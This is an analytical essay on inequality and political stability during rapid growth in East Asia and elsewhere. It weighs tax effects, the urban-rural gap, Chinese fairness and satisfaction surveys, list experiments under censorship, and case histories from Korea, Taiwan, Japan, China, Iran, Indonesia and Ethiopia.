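Taxes and benefits had a small effect on inequality during the booms. In Japan, they cut the Gini coefficient by about a tenth in 1981, from 0.35 to 0.31, and by a third in 2021, from 0.57 to 0.38, according to a survey that records income both before and after them. The effect grew mostly because many more people were retired and living on pensions. Taxes and benefits therefore keep Japan from being far more unequal today, but they explain little about why it was so equal in 1970.

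China has been slow to build such a system. Few people pay its progressive income tax, and the property tax is still limited to pilot schemes in a few cities, according to Whyte's *Xi Jinping Confronts Inequality*. The government introduced minimum-income payments for poor urban families in 1999 but did not extend them to the whole countryside until 2007, almost 30 years after the reforms began. Even then, the average urban recipient got more than three times as much as the average rural one.

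Health insurance spread faster once the government made it a priority. In Whyte's surveys, 15 percent of rural people had public coverage in 2004 and 94 percent in 2014.

### Wages, profits and the places left behind

A country's labor share can fall during a boom even if every worker gets a raise. While farms still have workers to spare, factories can hire more people without raising pay much, so most of the extra output goes to profits. Cai reports that China's labor share fell to a low of 49.1 percent in 2007 and recovered to 53.6 percent by 2023, still below its level in the early 1990s. The share of income that reaches households also recovered, from 55.5 percent in 2008 to 61.2 percent in 2023.

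That second set of figures may be too high. In The East is Read's *Wang Xiaolu's alternative tally of who gets China's national income*, the economist Wang Xiaolu argues that the national accounts leave out much of what the government collects, especially from land sales. If he is right, households' share of income is smaller than in the official figures.

Korea's labor share rose during its boom, but partly because farmers and shopkeepers became employees, whose pay the accounts record as wages.

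A change in how income is measured also explains part of the recent narrowing between city and country in China. The official ratio of urban to rural income fell from a peak of 3.33 to 2.34 in 2024, but a new definition of income that the statistics bureau adopted in 2013 cut the ratio by 8 percent on its own. Sicular, Cai and Gustafsson (2025) calculated this effect in *China's Urban-Rural Income Gap* from years for which the bureau published both versions. On the old definition, the 2024 ratio would be about 2.54, so the change accounts for about a fifth of the apparent fall.

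Sicular and colleagues see a larger problem with the usual comparison. When a successful villager moves to a city, their income counts as urban, so the rural average covers only those who stayed. The researchers instead grouped people by their 2002 household registration, wherever they lived later. City people earned 2.45 times as much as rural people in 2002, but only 1.61 times as much in 2023. The usual measure, adjusted for the change in definition, still gave 2.47 in 2023. On the researchers' measure, the city-country gap now accounts for less than 10 percent of national inequality, down from 26 percent in 2002.

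People who started out rural therefore gained a great deal, but many of them did so by leaving the countryside. The migrants tended to be better educated and more enterprising than their neighbors. Those who stayed are in much the same position as the older miners who never left Japan's coalfields. In 2024 farming still employed 22 percent of China's workers but produced less than 7 percent of its output.

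## Opinion surveys on fairness, satisfaction and trust

Even the poorer half of China's population became much better off during the boom. Opinion surveys give some idea of whether people were happier for it and thought the result was fair, which income records can't show. Life satisfaction fell during the layoffs of the 1990s, while most people continued to accept rising inequality until at least 2014. By 2023, far fewer thought the system was fair.

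### The tunnel effect

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, explain why people might put up with growing inequality for a while. They compare it to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts to move, drivers stuck in the left lane cheer up because they expect their turn to come soon. If their own lane stays stuck, they suspect foul play, and some will cross the line between the lanes.

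A person's welfare in this account depends on their income now and on what they expect to earn later. A neighbor's promotion leaves current income unchanged but is good news about the future. In simplified form:

effect of a neighbor's gain = rise in own expected income × weight placed on the future − envy

While hope outweighs envy, everyone feels better off, including people whose incomes have not moved. Their tolerance of others' gains is "like a credit that falls due at a certain date." If the gains they expect never come, supporters of the existing order become its enemies. On this account, the passage of time is enough to set off a revolt, whereas James Davies thought it took a slump. Rulers may get no warning, since the calm early years make them complacent.

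The effect depends on people being able to imagine themselves in the place of those who are getting ahead, which is unlikely if the gains go to one ethnic group or to foreigners. It also depends on how they explain success. If they think the winners were lucky, they can hope to be lucky next, but if they blame favoritism, they will resent the winners from the start. Where people credit hard work and talent, Hirschman and Rothschild think the result could go either way.

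The article's best evidence is a 1961 survey of the favelas, or shantytowns, of Rio de Janeiro, when Brazil was growing fast. Nearly half of the residents said their situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten had seen little change. Yet most agreed that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, mainly because friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found jobs. The rest of the evidence is mostly observers' impressions of countries such as Mexico, so the article doesn't test its idea as well as it states it.

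### Life satisfaction during China's boom

Output per person in China rose about fourfold between 1990 and 2010. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) looked for a matching rise in well-being in six surveys. The longest-running, the World Values Survey, asked people to rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.29 in 1990 to 6.53 in 2001, then recovered to 6.76 in 2007. Based on the usual difference in satisfaction between richer and poorer countries, a fourfold rise in income should have raised the average by 0.6 to 1 point.

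Poorer people accounted for most of the decline. In 1990, 65 percent of the poorest third and 68 percent of the richest third rated their lives at 7 or higher. By 2007 the figures were 42 percent and 71 percent. If each third contained about 300 people, sampling error could explain a change of roughly 8 points, but not the 23-point drop among the poorest third.

Easterlin and colleagues blame the fall in satisfaction in China on unemployment and the loss of the iron rice bowl, with its guaranteed jobs and benefits. Satisfaction was lowest between 2000 and 2005, when urban unemployment peaked. In 2002, 48 percent of people in a Pew survey said China's economy was in bad shape, although output was growing quickly. In 2010, 7 percent said so. Satisfaction followed the same U-shaped path in former communist countries in Europe, where output collapsed. People in both places lost jobs and benefits,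 so those losses explain the pattern better than growth does.

Layoffs can also lower satisfaction among people who keep their jobs, because they start to worry about being next. This helps explain how a few percent of workers losing their jobs each year could affect a country's average satisfaction.

Easterlin, Wang and Wang, in *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015*, extended the satisfaction series to 2012, when the average was 6.85, well below the 1990 figure. Income inequality and coal use, their proxy for pollution, kept rising both while satisfaction was falling and while it was recovering, so neither could have caused the turnaround. The gap in satisfaction between rich and poor has narrowed since the early 2000s.

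In *Economic growth and the human lot*, a commentary on the 2012 article, Knight agrees that satisfaction was lowest when economic insecurity was highest, but thinks relative income may also matter. Chinese people compare themselves mainly with others in their own village or city, so a raise brings less satisfaction when the neighbors get one too. That might help explain why rural people reported higher well-being than city people in 2002 despite having much lower incomes.

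The unemployment explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is just two series that each turned around once. Anything else that got worse in the late 1990s and improved after 2005 would fit just as well. In addition, some of the rise in measured unemployment in 2002 came from the redesign of the household survey.

The high starting point is another weakness. The 1990 survey took place a year after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, when complaining to a stranger may have seemed unwise. Easterlin and colleagues defend the 1990 score of 7.29 because it is close to the 7.26 in data from the Soviet Union, and because scores were high in every income group. But if people in both countries were afraid to complain, their scores would also have been high and nearly equal. The fall between the late 1990s and 2000–2005 is more certain, because separate surveys that began later in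 the 1990s also show it.

### Four rounds of questions about fairness

When satisfaction was lowest, most Chinese people still said that the economy rewarded effort. The Harvard sociologist Martin Whyte and colleagues at Peking University ran a national survey on inequality in 2004 and repeated it in 2009 and 2014. Whyte asked the same questions again in 2023 with Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky of Stanford. The figures below come from Mazzocco and Kennedy's *Is It Me or the Economic System?* and the BBC's *Xi Jinping is worried about the economy*. The percentages cover people aged 20 to 60.

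| | 2004 | 2009 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people surveyed | 3,267 | 2,967 | 2,507 | 33,075 in three rounds |
| Method | Face to face | Face to face | Face to face | Online |
| Agree that effort is always rewarded | 62% | over 60% | over 60% | 28% |
| Say their family is better off than five years earlier | nearly 60% | 72% | 77% | 39% |
| Expect to be better off in five years | nearly 60% | 69% | 73% | about 47% |

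People also changed their minds about why others are poor. From 2004 to 2014, they mainly blamed lack of ability, lack of effort and low education. In 2023, unequal opportunity ranked first, up from fifth, and an unfair economic structure ranked third, up from ninth. Respondents in 2023 were more likely to attribute wealth to connections and a privileged start than to talent and hard work.

In *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the journal article on these surveys, Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte (2025) see no imminent threat to political stability, but they expect the public to be more skeptical when China's leaders ask for help with the country's problems.

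The main weakness of the comparison is the change in survey method. In 2023 the researchers used Alipay, a popular payment app, according to Zhang's *Chinese now more likely to blame being poor on inequality, unfair system*. Online samples tend to differ from the general population. For example, users of SoJump, a large Chinese survey platform, are younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole, according to *Evaluating SoJump.com as a tool for online behavioral research in China*. Whyte's team weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, education and province, but weighting cannot correct for traits the census does not record, such as how frustrated someone is.

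People may also answer differently on a screen. Many tend to agree with an interviewer in person, which would have raised the share who said in 2014 that effort is always rewarded. They may also be more willing to blame the system without an interviewer present. Both tendencies would make people look more critical in 2023 than in 2014 even if opinions had stayed the same. Because the researchers did not use both methods in the same year, nobody can say how much of the 34-point drop came from the switch.

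The change in survey method probably doesn't explain the whole shift in opinion. The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei analyzed national surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014 and found that criticism of inequality had already increased between 2009 and 2014, before the method changed. The economy also slowed a great deal between 2014 and 2023, so I would expect people's view of their prospects to have worsened. I trust the direction of the shift but not its exact size. Its timing is also uncertain, because the nine-year gap includes the property slump and the lockdowns of 2022 as well as the slowdown.

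Later research is less gloomy. In a survey reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, 43 percent of respondents expected to be better off in a year, 49 percent expected little change and 8 percent expected to be worse off. This one-year outlook isn't comparable with Whyte's five-year question. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban 2025) describes a study comparing China with the United States and Germany, in which Chinese respondents attributed inequality more to hard work and talent than to luck. This does not contradict Whyte's results, since blaming connections is different from blaming luck.

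### How well China fits the tunnel effect

China seems at first to match Hirschman and Rothschild's account closely. People tolerated a large rise in inequality for years, and then many stopped believing that the system was fair.

However, the tunnel effect is about people whose own situation is not improving, and most Chinese families were becoming better off. In the 2004 survey, 63 percent of all respondents, including those over 60, said their living standard had improved over the previous five years, and about 75 percent said so in 2009. They may have accepted inequality because of their own gains rather than because others' success gave them hope. The economist Ren Mu gives this simpler explanation in an interview with Feng (2024), *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows*, arguing that people who believe they can still advance in absolute terms do not much care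 about inequality.

Opinions also turned after growth slowed, which fits Davies's theory at least as well as Hirschman and Rothschild's, since they expected tolerance to run out even if growth continued. Only annual surveys could show whether opinions in China began to change before growth slowed.

Their point about how people explain success has better support. Belguise, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,000 people in China online and showed some of them examples of people who had become rich through the market reforms with little ability or effort. Seeing the examples reduced support for redistribution by about 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average person ahead of only 4 percent of the others. In the working paper, *Not My Money to Touch* (Chen, Huang and Mo, 2023), respondents thought such windfalls were about as fair as winning a lottery and much more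 legitimate than wealth from corruption. Reminding people of China's growth made no significant difference to their views.

Chinese respondents seem willing to accept luck but not favoritism, much as Hirschman and Rothschild predicted. The 2023 answers about connections are therefore more worrying for the government than those about family finances. A return to faster growth might restore people's optimism about their own incomes, but it would do less to persuade them that others had earned theirs fairly.

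### Inequality and trust in government

Whyte's early surveys tested the idea of a "social volcano," that anger about inequality would eventually erupt and threaten the Communist Party. China's leaders had concentrated on the threat from income gaps since 2000, according to *China's Dormant and Active Social Volcanoes*. Whyte concluded that the social volcano was a myth.

*Is the social volcano still dormant?* (Whyte and Im, 2014) compared 12 measures of opinion from 2004 and 2009 and found no general rise in anger, although income gaps had grown and export factories had just laid off millions of migrants. Villagers, who had the most to complain about, were often less critical than city people. Whyte and Im argue that most protests come from abuses of power, such as when officials mistreat people and leave them no way to get redress. But their surveys did not ask about such abuses, so that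 explanation relies on other research.

*Revisiting China's Social Volcano* (Lei, 2020) found that people who were unhappy with income inequality were more likely than others to distrust their local government. Those who thought inequality betrayed China's socialist principles were more likely to distrust the central government as well.

Whyte and Lei can both be right, because Whyte described the average citizen and Lei described the critics. When critics are few, their distrust has little political effect. Lei's finding became more important as their number grew, and it suggests that the change of opinion by 2023 could have somewhat reduced trust in the government. It does not prove that inequality causes distrust, since a family that loses its land to a corrupt official has reason to resent both the official and the rich.

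Records of recent protests fit Whyte's view somewhat better. The China Dissent Monitor, which collects reports of protests, counted 18 percent more of them in the second quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. At least three in four were about economic grievances, but often specific ones such as low wages, land seizures and problems with new homes. People with such complaints are demanding what they think they are owed, which is different from objecting to the income gap itself.

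### What surveys under censorship can show

Answers about trust are the hardest to interpret, because people may fear the consequences of criticizing the government. When researchers ask Chinese citizens directly, more than 90 percent usually say they support the party or the government. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick tested these answers with a list experiment.

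One group sees three harmless statements and reports how many they agree with, without saying which. Another group sees the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 means about 70 percent agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell what any individual thinks. Carter and colleagues ran a survey like this online in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time.

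| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 85–89% | just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I fear the consequences | 8% (of those unwilling to protest) | nearly 40% |

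Carter and colleagues regard the list-experiment figures for support as upper limits, because some respondents may still have worried about online surveillance. They recommend that scholars stop using direct questions to measure political opinions in China.

The size of the gap is uncertain. A list experiment with about 1,000 people in each group typically has a margin of error of around 8 points, and other researchers have found smaller gaps. One list experiment found no concealment, though Carter and colleagues object that its statements were too easy to check and that some people counted on their fingers in front of the interviewer. Another study, of trust in local and central government, found gaps of 5 to 14 points.

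Questions about satisfaction and fairness are probably safer to answer honestly. In 2004 only 32 percent of respondents told Whyte's interviewers they were satisfied with their living standard, which suggests that people were not afraid to report dissatisfaction. Blaming poverty on an unfair economic system is closer to criticizing the government, so the early surveys may have understated how many people held this view.

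Survey trends can be useful even when the levels are wrong, as long as people hide their views to about the same degree each time. China's government tightened its control over speech after Xi Jinping took power in 2012. If that made people more careful, the real increase in criticism between 2009 and 2014 was probably larger than the one Lei measured. The later shift to online surveys might have had the opposite effect by making people franker.

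Caution can also create a false link between two opinions. A nervous person might tell an interviewer both that inequality is acceptable and that the local government is trustworthy, while a bolder person might criticize both. Lei's correlation could come partly from such differences in caution. Testing this would require a list experiment that covered both subjects.

### Surveys from Japan, Korea and Taiwan

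Japan was a democracy throughout its boom, so its surveys mostly avoid this problem. From 1958 the government regularly asked people to place their standard of living on a five-step scale. About 72 percent chose one of the three middle steps in 1958, and about 90 percent did by the early 1970s. The scale encouraged this answer, since all three steps had "middle" in their names, but the rise fits the income records, which show that Japan stayed fairly equal as it grew.

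Researchers disagree about whether the Japanese became more satisfied. Easterlin and colleagues say that life satisfaction in Japan stayed flat after growth took off in the late 1950s, as it later seemed to do in China. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that the wording of the Japanese question had changed several times, and that comparing only answers to the same question showed satisfaction generally rising during the boom years. Their objection is strong, because a flat trend across different questions is weak evidence that nothing changed. It does not apply to China's World Values Survey series, which uses one question throughout.

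The survey evidence for the other two economies, Korea and Taiwan, starts late. Satisfaction in Korea did not rise between 1990 and the mid-2000s, even though income per person roughly doubled. But the country had already been growing fast for three decades by 1990. Taiwan's main academic survey of social attitudes began in the mid-1980s, when the island was still under martial law and its Gini coefficient had already stopped falling.

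## Case histories of governments under rapid growth

Protests, strikes and elections are well documented even in Korea and Taiwan, where surveys started late. Case histories can establish the order of events and sometimes the motive behind a decision. Both matter here because several reforms that look like responses to protest came before it.

Case histories can't show how common a pattern is, because historians mostly write about governments that faced a crisis and rarely about fast-growing countries with quiet politics, such as Malta and Botswana. The growth rates in the table are rounded from national accounts.

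| Episode | Who pressed for change | Their leverage | What the government gave up | Output growth at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960 | Unions, students, Socialists | Huge street protests | Its prime minister, then constitutional revision | 13% |
| Korea, 1987 | Students, opposition politicians, then factory workers | Nationwide protests a year before the Seoul Olympics | Direct elections, freer unions | 12% |
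| Taiwan, 1986–87 | Opposition politicians, later farmers and workers | Votes and foreign opinion | Martial law, the ban on new parties | 12% |
| China, 1989 | Students and city residents | Occupation of Tiananmen Square | Nothing | 4% |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Clergy, merchants, students, oil workers | Strikes that stopped oil exports | Everything, too late | Output fell |
| Indonesia, 1998 | Students, then Suharto's own ministers | A collapsing currency | Suharto, then free elections | −13% |
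| Ethiopia, 2015–18 | Oromo and Amhara protesters | Road blockades, attacks on foreign-owned farms and factories | Its prime minister, political prisoners | 7–10% |

### Korea: elections, then strikes

Chun Doo Hwan, the general who took power after President Park Chung Hee's assassination in 1979, began to loosen political controls in late 1983. He let expelled students return to their campuses and lifted bans on politicians. Students used the opening to organize. In the mid-1980s more than 3,000 of them took factory jobs illegally to help workers form unions, and in the 1985 parliamentary election students campaigned for a new opposition party that did well in the cities.

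In April 1987 Chun announced that he would allow no further discussion of direct presidential elections. A month later, Catholic priests revealed that police had tortured a student to death. About a million people joined the protests that followed in June, including office workers who had stayed out of earlier ones. On June 29 Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae Woo, promised direct elections, a freer press and an amnesty for political prisoners.

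Growth helps to explain the size of the crowds, since industrial policy had gathered workers into a few large complexes and the expansion of universities had brought students together. But the army had put down an uprising in Kwangju in 1980, killing at least a couple of hundred people, and the regime survived. By 1987 using troops would have done the regime more harm. Seoul was about to host the Olympics, President Reagan had written to Chun urging restraint, and people were protesting in cities across the country.

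Slater and Wong (2012) add that the ruling party expected to win a free election. Roh won in December with 37 percent of the vote, while two opposition leaders split 55 percent. A single opposition candidate would probably have beaten him.

The strikes came after the political concession. In early July, workers at Hyundai Engine in Ulsan set up an independent union to demand better pay and conditions, according to *The Great Labor Uprising of 1987*. By late August strikes had spread across the country. Multinational Monitor (1989) put the total for 1987 at 3,500 strikes. Between 1986 and 1989 the number of unions nearly tripled and their membership nearly doubled.

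South Korea introduced a national minimum wage and a public pension in 1988 and extended health insurance to the whole population in 1989. Chun Doo-hwan's government had promised all three in 1986 and passed the minimum wage and pension laws that December, half a year before the June uprising. The ruling party had done poorly in the 1985 election and would soon have to choose a new president, so fear of losing support explains the reforms better than fear of the 1987 protesters. The uprising probably affected how generous the reforms were. *Labor Repression, Democracy, and Growth in South Korea* (Lee and Lane, 2023) reports that the minimum wage was higher than people had expected before the transition.

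Korea's output grew by 12 percent in 1988 and 7 percent in 1989, but Time reported in 1990 that officials and workers feared the economic miracle was ending. It also reported that wages had risen 90 percent since 1986 and that 10,000 riot police had fought striking shipyard workers in Ulsan.

Lee and Lane find that the strikes may have helped industry. They used newspaper archives to count labor disputes by industry and province. Factories in the places with the most disputes raised productivity and machinery per worker more than other factories did. Lee and Lane conclude that employers who could no longer count on cheap labor had to invest instead. That is plausible, but the disputes were concentrated in the heavy industries of the southeast, which the government had favored since the 1970s and which might have pulled ahead anyway. They describe their results as preliminary.

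### Taiwan: health insurance ahead of schedule

The Kuomintang (KMT), the party that lost China's civil war, ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949. *State Reformation and the Formation of a Newly Emerging Welfare State* (Lin, 2004) traces the party's retreat to three events in 1979 that had little to do with economic growth: the United States broke off diplomatic relations, Beijing began a campaign for peaceful unification, and the government suppressed an opposition rally in the city of Kaohsiung. The KMT justified its rule by claiming to be the government of all China, so losing American recognition weakened it at home as well as abroad.

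Opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party in September 1986, defying a ban on new parties. The founding followed half a year of street demonstrations, according to Sound Traces' *Martial Law Lifted in Taiwan*. President Chiang Ching-kuo let the party exist, and he ended martial law in July 1987. New security rules replaced it, and the dissident Kang Ning-hsiang told a reporter that the political environment was still largely unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight* (1987).

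Chiang's motive for ending martial law is uncertain. According to *Reform in Taiwan*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, his advisers wanted to improve Taiwan's image abroad, and most people in opinion polls did not want martial law to end. The polls are probably weak evidence of public opinion, because few people living under martial law would have told a pollster they wanted it to end.

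Lin's account of health insurance has the clearest evidence of motive. The trial program that the government began for farmers in 1985 lost 800 million Taiwan dollars in two years, which gave officials good reason to shelve it. But farmers held 1,800 rallies and demonstrations in 1988, more than in the previous five years combined, and elections were approaching, so in October the KMT extended the program to all farmers.

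The government had planned to introduce national health insurance in 2000. After the opposition gained ground in several elections, it moved the start to 1995, in time for that year's legislative election. The first head of the insurance bureau described the process as "seven years to plan, one year for deliberation, and three days to implement." The state paid 40 percent of premiums for workers, 70 percent for farmers and 100 percent for the poor.

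Wong notes that in much of the democratizing world, the right to vote has not brought the social equality people hoped for. Growth probably made the difference in Korea and Taiwan, because it gave their governments enough new revenue each year to pay for a large program without taking much from anyone.

Taiwan's workers won less than its farmers. In February 1988 bus drivers in Taoyuan, who earned about 70 US cents an hour for overtime, struck for five days and won larger bonuses, according to Ho's *The Lifting of Martial Law*. Their leader, Ceng Maoxing, lost his job soon afterwards and later went to prison for his part in another strike. Union membership peaked in 1989, and Ho blames the decline on police action, the dismissal of organizers and the move of factory jobs to mainland China and Southeast Asia.

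### Japan: a growth plan older than the protests

Japan was already a democracy in 1960, and the protests that year were over foreign policy. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi wanted to renew the security treaty with the United States, and in May police carried Socialist members out of parliament so that his party could approve it. In June, according to *Japan's Streets of Rage* (Kapur, 2020), protesters mobbed a car carrying American envoys, whom a US Marine helicopter had to rescue, and a student died when radicals fought police inside the parliament compound. The treaty took effect, but Kishi resigned in July.

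His successor, Hayato Ikeda, proposed to double national income within ten years. The National Diet Library's *Proposal by IKEDA Cabinet to double people's income* describes how the government shifted its aims from politics to the economy, under the slogan "tolerance and perseverance." According to Willamette University's *AMPO*, Ikeda also gave up Kishi's long effort to revise the constitution.

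Ikeda had announced the idea for the plan in a speech in Hiroshima in March 1959, more than a year before the protests, according to Chansoria (2022). But the protests brought him to office and gave him a reason to make incomes his main theme. The welfare reforms of the time also predated the protests. Japan achieved universal health insurance and pensions in 1961 through laws that Kishi's government had passed in 1958 and 1959, when his party was competing with a strong Socialist opposition.

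Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party won the election of November 1960 comfortably, and output doubled in about seven years. Workers at the bottom of the labor market gained too. The Ministry of Finance notes that pay rose even in small firms and farming, where productivity was still low.

### China: changing the goal when growth slowed

Many scholars think China's Communist Party depends on performance legitimacy. The National Interest's *China’s Economic Slowdown Will Not Stop the CCP Anytime Soon* describes a bargain after the 1989 crackdown, when Deng Xiaoping ruled out political reform but kept the country open to economic growth. On this view, a long slowdown should endanger the Party. Perry objects in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?* that people can approve of leaders and their programs without accepting the regime's moral right to rule.

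China's growth fell from about 10 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2019, and the party stayed firmly in control. Holbig (2021), in *Covid-19 and the Moving Target of a Moderately Prosperous Society*, attributes the party's continued control partly to its redefinition of success. Deng had promised a "moderately prosperous society", which he defined as a fourfold rise in output between 1980 and 2000. China reached this goal in 1995. A later goal was to double 2010 output by 2020, which required growth of 7.2 percent a year.

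When growth was about to fall below 7 percent in 2014, Xi Jinping called the slower pace the "New Normal." In 2017 the party declared that China's main problem was no longer backward production but unbalanced development and people's need for a better life. The pandemic shrank the economy by 6.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020, and the government then set no growth target for the year. By the official growth rates, output in 2020 was about 1.94 times its 2010 level, just short of double. Xi announced in July 2021 that China had achieved the moderately prosperous society anyway.

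Holbig argues that growth does not automatically produce public support for a government. Her evidence shows that the party prepared people for slower growth, but it comes from official language and statistics, so it can't show whether they were persuaded. A government that censors the press and allows no rival party can also survive without persuading anyone.

*Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle* emphasizes the state's ability to change course when its policies cause harm. The abolition of the farm tax in 2006 is a good example. A 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article argued that after growth fell to 3 percent in 2022, the Communist Party turned increasingly to law to justify its rule.

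The party also made a large concession in that bad year. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, and within two weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were hurting the economy, so the protests may have affected only the timing.

### Iran: an oil boom and a short slump

Iran's oil income roughly quadrupled after the price rise of 1973–74. The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, nearly doubled the spending in his five-year plan against the advice of his own economists. Ports clogged, rents soared and prices rose by about a quarter in 1977. The government blamed shopkeepers for profiteering and fined or jailed thousands of them. That turned the bazaar merchants, who had long financed the mosques, against the state. In 1975 the shah also replaced the existing parties with a single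 one, which left critics no legal outlet.

A new prime minister cut spending in 1977, and construction jobs disappeared. Protests began in the holy city of Qom in January 1978 and recurred about every 40 days, when mourners gathered for people the police had killed. The shah, who was secretly ill with cancer, alternated between concessions and force. He freed prisoners and closed casinos, then appointed a military government. Strikes that autumn cut oil output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a fraction of that. The shah left Iran in January 1979.

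The historian Ervand Abrahamian blames the Iranian revolution on a shah who modernized the economy but refused to modernize politics, which is close to Samuel Huntington's argument about institutions. Theda Skocpol, a sociologist of revolutions, stresses oil revenue, which let the state do without popular support, and the network of mosques that could organize opposition. Charles Kurzman, another sociologist, doubts that any such cause made the revolution predictable. He argues that people joined once they believed enough others would. His doubts about economic causes are well founded, since the oil workers whose strikes did the most damage were among the best-paid workers in the country.

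### Indonesia: a financial crisis and a divided elite

General Suharto had ruled Indonesia through three decades of rapid growth when the Asian financial crisis reached the country in 1997. The rupiah fell from about 2,400 to the dollar to more than 10,000 within months. Firms that had borrowed in dollars could not repay, and output shrank by 13 percent in 1998. Suharto agreed to reforms in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund, but then protected his children's businesses from the reforms.

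In May 1998 Suharto's government raised fuel prices. Security forces shot dead four students at a Jakarta university, and more than 1,000 people died in the riots that followed, many of which targeted the ethnic Chinese minority. Students occupied the parliament building. Suharto resigned after 14 ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet. His successor, B. J. Habibie, allowed free elections in 1999. Growth recovered to between 4 and 5 percent a year, well below its earlier pace.

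The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky attributes Suharto's fall more to the split inside the elite than to the slump. Suharto's supporters included Chinese-Indonesian business owners, who could move their money abroad, and military and family firms, which could not. They wanted opposite policies, so he could not satisfy both. Malaysia's output fell by 7 percent in the same year, but its government could impose capital controls without dividing its supporters, and it won the next election.

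Slater and Wong group Indonesia with Korea and Taiwan as a place where the ruling party gave up dictatorship from a position of strength, though they concede it is their most controversial case. Suharto's party, Golkar, claimed 74 percent of the vote in 1997 and won 22 percent in 1999. It served in every later coalition up to the time they wrote, but a party that loses two-thirds of its vote in two years is acting from weakness, trying to keep what power it can.

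### Ethiopia: fast growth up to the war

Ethiopia's official growth averaged more than 9 percent a year from 2004 to 2019. A coalition of four parties governed the country, one for each of three large ethnic groups and one for the south. The party from Tigray, a region with about 6 percent of the population, dominated the coalition.

In 2014 Ethiopian officials published a plan to expand the capital, Addis Ababa, into the surrounding farmland of Oromia, the region of the country's largest ethnic group. Farmers expected to lose their land for little compensation. Protests in late 2015 soon widened to include complaints about political exclusion, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The government dropped the plan in January 2016, but the protests went on. Crowds blocked roads and burned foreign-owned farms and factories, attacking the investment that growth depended on.

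Ethiopia's prime minister resigned in February 2018. His successor, Abiy Ahmed, an Oromo, freed prisoners and made peace with Eritrea, then merged the coalition into a single party. The Tigrayan leaders refused to join and held their own regional election in 2020 after Abiy postponed the national one. War began that November and lasted two years. Estimates of the death toll run as high as several hundred thousand. Official economic growth stayed above 5 percent throughout, but the wartime figures left out Tigray.

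Explanations of the conflict in Ethiopia center on the 1995 constitution, which organized the regions along ethnic lines and gave them the right to secede. The regions built up their own armed forces, so when the coalition broke, each side had soldiers. Other accounts put more blame on Abiy's drive to centralize power, or on Eritrea, whose army fought in Tigray. Growth contributed at most indirectly, by raising the value of land around the capital.

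### Do governments fall when growth stops?

Iran and Indonesia support the idea that governments fall when growth stops, as James Davies would have expected. In both countries, the slump came within about two years of very fast growth and took away the money that had held the ruler's supporters together. The statistical evidence on recessions also supports this idea.

But governments survive most slumps. Even a severe recession raises the yearly chance of a move toward democracy to only about 12 percent, by Burke and Leigh's figures. Korea's output shrank by 4.9 percent in 1980 (Kim and Topel, *Labor Markets and Economic Growth*, 1995), and Chun built a harsher dictatorship that year. China's government survived the 1989 slowdown by using force and the 2022 slowdown by making a concession.

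Ruling parties also loosen their hold on power or break up during booms. Korea and Taiwan began moving to democracy when growth was about 12 percent, and Ethiopia's ruling coalition broke up when growth was 7 percent or more. Slater and Wong explain the two East Asian cases well. A ruling party with a strong record can expect to win free elections, so it has most to gain from allowing them just after its popularity has peaked. Slater and Wong call this moment the "bittersweet spot." A party that waits too long faces defeat or revenge, which gives it a reason to fight to stay in power.

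Their theory is hard to test because the warning that power has peaked can be a bad election, a recession, a protest or pressure from a foreign ally, and nearly every government faces one of these within a decade. In 2012 they judged that Singapore's ruling party was ideally placed to concede, but it has kept the old system and continued to win elections. They thought Malaysia's ruling party had missed its chance in 1998, but it held power for another 20 years before losing an election in 2018.

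The claim therefore holds up best for one kind of event. Most rulers who were thrown out lost power in a slump, while those who chose to open up often did so in good times. Ethiopia fits neither pattern, and its government had the weakest agreement about how to share power.

### Did scarce labor give workers leverage?

Multinational Monitor argued in 1989 that rapid growth had used up Korea's spare labor by the late 1970s and early 1980s, forcing employers to bid wages up. Wage data support this. Kim and Topel found that real wages in Korea tripled between 1971 and 1987, in line with output per worker, although the government restricted unions for most of that time and banned strikes for much of it. Officials also told employers to limit raises to 80 percent of the sum of inflation and productivity growth, but after 1975 raises far exceeded that limit for several years. Mazumdar concludes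 that Korean firms could not hire endless workers at a fixed wage.

Workers used this leverage by quitting. Kim and Topel report that 60 percent of new manufacturing jobs in Korea ended within a year. Ho reports that Taiwanese workers under martial law also changed jobs often or started small businesses. Governments could ban unions, but they could not easily stop people from leaving for a better offer. Amsden thinks the resulting raises contained social unrest in Korea, which would mean scarce labor helped the dictatorship as well as the workers.

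Labor scarcity does not explain the political gains well. Labor had been scarce in Korea for about a decade before 1987, but the great wave of strikes began within days of Roh's promise of elections. The strikers also wanted more than higher pay. *The Strains of Economic Growth* (1997) traces the unrest to inequality and to working conditions, including the suppression of unions. One activist quoted by Country Studies said, "We just want better working conditions and better status for workers."

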